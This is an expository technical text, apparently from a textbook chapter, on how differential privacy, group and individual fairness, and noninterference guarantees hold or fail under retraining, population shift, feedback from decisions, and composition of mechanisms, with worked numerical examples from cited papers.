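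With differentially private training, each use of a person's record adds to their privacy loss. Suppose a hospital retrains a policy every month on all its patients' records, with ε = 1 each time. If we add up the monthly losses, a patient whose record stays in the data for a year has a total privacy loss of 12. If the hospital instead updates the previous month's policy using only new patients' records, it uses each record once and each patient's total stays at 1, because further processing of a private policy adds nothing to the earlier patients' privacy loss.

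Without such protection, two versions of a policy can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose a company with 100 employees publishes their average salary, which is $40,000. One person joins, and the company publishes a new average of $40,200. Anyone can calculate the newcomer's salary as 101 × 40,200 − 100 × 40,000 = $60,200. An attacker who can compare a policy before and after retraining may be able to infer private data in a similar way.

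### When the population changes

Demographic parity can fail even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a steady job and nobody else, and 60% of each group has one. Then a factory that mostly employs people from group 1 closes, and that group's share falls to 45%. The lender still follows the same rule, but the approval rates now differ by 15 percentage points.

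A policy that obeys the speed limit in every state still obeys it if some states become more common. Noninterference and differential privacy also still hold, because neither depends on how common each input is, but the policy may now exceed a limit on mutual information that it met before.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how unfair an unchanged policy can become. Let B₀ and B₁ limit how far the distribution of applicants in each group can move. If the gap between the groups can grow by at most L₀ and L₁ for each unit of movement, then

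new gap ≤ old gap + L₀B₀ + L₁B₁.

In the factory example, we can measure how far a group's distribution moves by the largest change in the share of the group that fits any one description. An approval rate is such a share, so it can't change by more than the distribution moves, and L₀ and L₁ are both 1. Group 0 does not move and group 1 moves by 0.15, so the bound is 0.15, which is the actual gap. This method works without a model of why the population changes, but somebody must decide in advance how large a change to allow for. Chen and colleagues also applied income predictors trained on 2014 census data from American states to data from 2018, and found that such a shift can increase violations of demographic parity while reducing accuracy.

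Retraining a model on recent data does not reliably keep it fair. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.7 million cases from US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They defined fairness as equal model performance across race and sex. The performance gaps between groups changed over time in both the original models and regularly updated ones. Updating closed some of the gaps that had shifted and widened others.

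### When decisions change the population

A lender's own decisions can cause the shift. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a fairness constraint can then harm the group it is meant to protect. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100, and the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default.

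| Probability of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | +35 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +12.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −25 |

A bank that maximises profit lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Demographic parity may require it to lend to more people in the poorer group. On average, these extra loans raise the credit scores of people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, but lower the scores of those below 67%. So as the bank lends to more of the group, the group's average score first rises and then falls.

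In a model of a single round of lending, Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can make a group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. Under a mild assumption, unconstrained profit maximisation never makes it fall. In some cases, demographic parity lowers the score when equal opportunity does not. A fall is less likely if the bank underestimates how often the poorer group repays, because some of the extra borrowers are then more likely to repay than the bank thinks. The model assumes that refusing a loan has no effect on the average score.

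A model trained to be fair may become unfair after deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that change the population they predict, cites two studies in which this happened.

But a fairer policy can also benefit the bank. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies by how they perform on the populations they produce. An applicant might have an 80% chance of repaying a loan, which is the bank's break-even point, and repaying it might raise the chance of repaying the next one to 85%. A second loan would then earn the bank 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, and the bank can refuse that loan if the applicant defaults on the first. The first loan therefore costs the bank nothing on average and is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in the next round.

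Applicants slightly below 80% are nearly as valuable, and a bank that gives some weight to fairness lends to more of them in the poorer group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a bank that puts little or no weight on fairness could always choose a fairer policy that does at least as well on both profit and fairness once the population has changed, and better on one of them. The proof concerns a kind of fairness that aims to improve the worse-off group's position and never lowers any group's approval rate. If the bank aims to equalise the groups, it may refuse more people in the better-off group, and its gain on one group must then outweigh its loss on the other.

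In experiments with American credit scores, policies that gave fairness little weight did worse in this sense than fairer ones. The comparison leaves out what the bank loses before the population changes. The result also depends on how the bank measures its losses. If it counts wrong decisions instead of money, it can benefit from defaults, because a borrower whose score has fallen sharply is easier to classify. A gain for the bank therefore doesn't prove that borrowers are better off.

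### Several mechanisms on the same data

Speed limits are easy to combine. If a robot obeys a limit of 6 km/h everywhere and another of 4 km/h in corridors, both hold together. They still hold when it is connected to a second robot, as long as the proof for each robot covers every input that robot could receive.

Differential privacy weakens by a known amount when mechanisms are combined, because their ε values add up. An analyst may question several mechanisms at once and use an answer from one to choose a question for another. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that under pure differential privacy, the total privacy loss in this case has the same best possible bound as for mechanisms that each answer only once. For approximate differential privacy, their bound was weaker than simple addition. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive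 Differential Privacy*, then proved the best possible bound for approximate differential privacy and several other versions, including Rényi differential privacy. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) notes that a designer can therefore analyse each mechanism separately, even if analysts will switch between them.

These theorems require the mechanisms to run independently. Suppose one agent uses a hidden coin toss to decide whether to publish h or its opposite, and a second agent publishes the result of the same toss. Each agent alone has ε = 0, but together they reveal h completely.

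### Fair decisions that are unfair together

Combining decisions that each satisfy group fairness can produce an unfair result, even when the decisions are independent. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two groups of applicants who are equally qualified on average. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the applicants are certain to be accepted and half have a 50% chance, so demographic parity holds. If everyone applies twice and the decisions are independent, the rate of getting at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% in group B, but 87.5% in group A, the average of 100% and 75%.

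Dwork and Ilvento regard this violation as partly a technicality, because the second application brings every pair of individuals closer together. But individual fairness can also fail. Suppose two students are so similar that their chances of admission to any college should differ by at most 0.1, and two colleges independently admit the first student with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.19 and 0.36, which differ by 0.17. The problem disappears if every student has at least a 50% chance at each college. The chance of being rejected by both is then a product of two numbers no greater than 1/2, so each college's difference contributes at most half its size to the overall difference.

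Competition between decisions can cause a larger problem. Imagine two people who are equally suited to a job, the first of whom is much more interested in household goods. A website has space for one advertisement. The household-goods advertiser bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2. The job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5 but loses whenever both advertisers bid. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though each advertiser bids fairly by the standard for its own product. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, however the website breaks ties.

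As a remedy, they propose that the website first choose an advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and only then ask whether that advertiser wants to bid. If it chooses each advertiser half the time, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the space stays empty more often. For the first person, the probability of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

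An advertiser that tries to correct the disparity on its own can hide it without removing it. Suppose the household-goods advertiser bids heavily for new mothers, so fewer women than men see the job advertisement. If the job advertiser responds by bidding more for women in general, men and women may see the advertisement at equal rates, but the extra views go to women without children, and mothers still rarely see it. The job advertiser may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

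Testing each component therefore cannot establish that a system is fair, and a system can be unfair without any one component being at fault. Systems of language models have the same problem. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) had models debate decisions about people's income and credit risk, in 20 combinations. It measured bias as the difference in accuracy between groups, and found that a combination's bias could not be predicted from the biases of its members.

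### Secure components connected in a loop

Generalised noninterference can fail when two systems that satisfy it send messages to each other. In an example by Daryl McCullough, which McLean analyses, two programs process confidential requests and send out a response to each one. A public user can send a cancel command. If a program has no request waiting, it may report "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. Each program satisfies generalised noninterference on its own. A report is compatible with any series of confidential requests, since the program may already have dealt with them all, and so is the absence of a report, because reporting is optional.

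If the programs are connected so that each one's confidential responses become requests to the other, a single request circulates forever, and one of the programs always has it. If both programs report that there is nothing to cancel, the public user knows that nobody has made a confidential request.

McLean adds probabilities to the example. Suppose a program with nothing waiting makes a report half the time, and passing a request on takes no time.

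| What the public user sees | No confidential request | A confidential request |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 25% | 50% |
| A report from the first program only | 25% | 25% |
| A report from the second program only | 25% | 25% |
| Reports from both | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program with access to confidential data could use this difference to send the public user about a sixth of a bit each time. If each program, running alone, is fast enough to clear its requests before any cancel command arrives, neither leaks anything by itself.

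The cause is the same as in refinement. A trajectory of the connected system must fit both programs, and every message one sends must match what the other receives. This rules out many trajectories that each program could produce alone, and one of those may be the third trajectory that generalised noninterference requires.

If messages flow in only one direction, no such loop arises, and McLean shows that the combined system still satisfies generalised noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also give a way to connect systems in a loop that preserves this property. A stronger requirement, called separability, still holds when systems are connected in a loop. It requires every possible confidential history, including outputs, to be compatible with every possible public history. But it forbids public events from affecting confidential ones, so a system that satisfies it could not, for instance,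 keep a confidential log of what public users do.

Even when a combination is secure, its proof may not follow directly from the proofs of its parts. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that satisfies generalised noninterference followed by one that satisfies ordinary noninterference. The proof for the second program assumes that its public inputs are the same in any two runs. The first program guarantees only that a run with matching public values exists, so the logic's core rules can't join the two proofs. Two speed limits don't have this problem, because each proof covers one trajectory at a time.

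A system whose own trajectories satisfy generalised noninterference can still leak a secret to a partner that interacts with it. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Olderog, 2023) describes a system with two public events. Under one value of the secret, the events are independent and can happen in either order, while under the other, the system picks the order. The possible orders are the same in both cases, so a passive observer learns nothing from them. But a partner that allows only one order always succeeds under the first value and sometimes gets stuck under the second.
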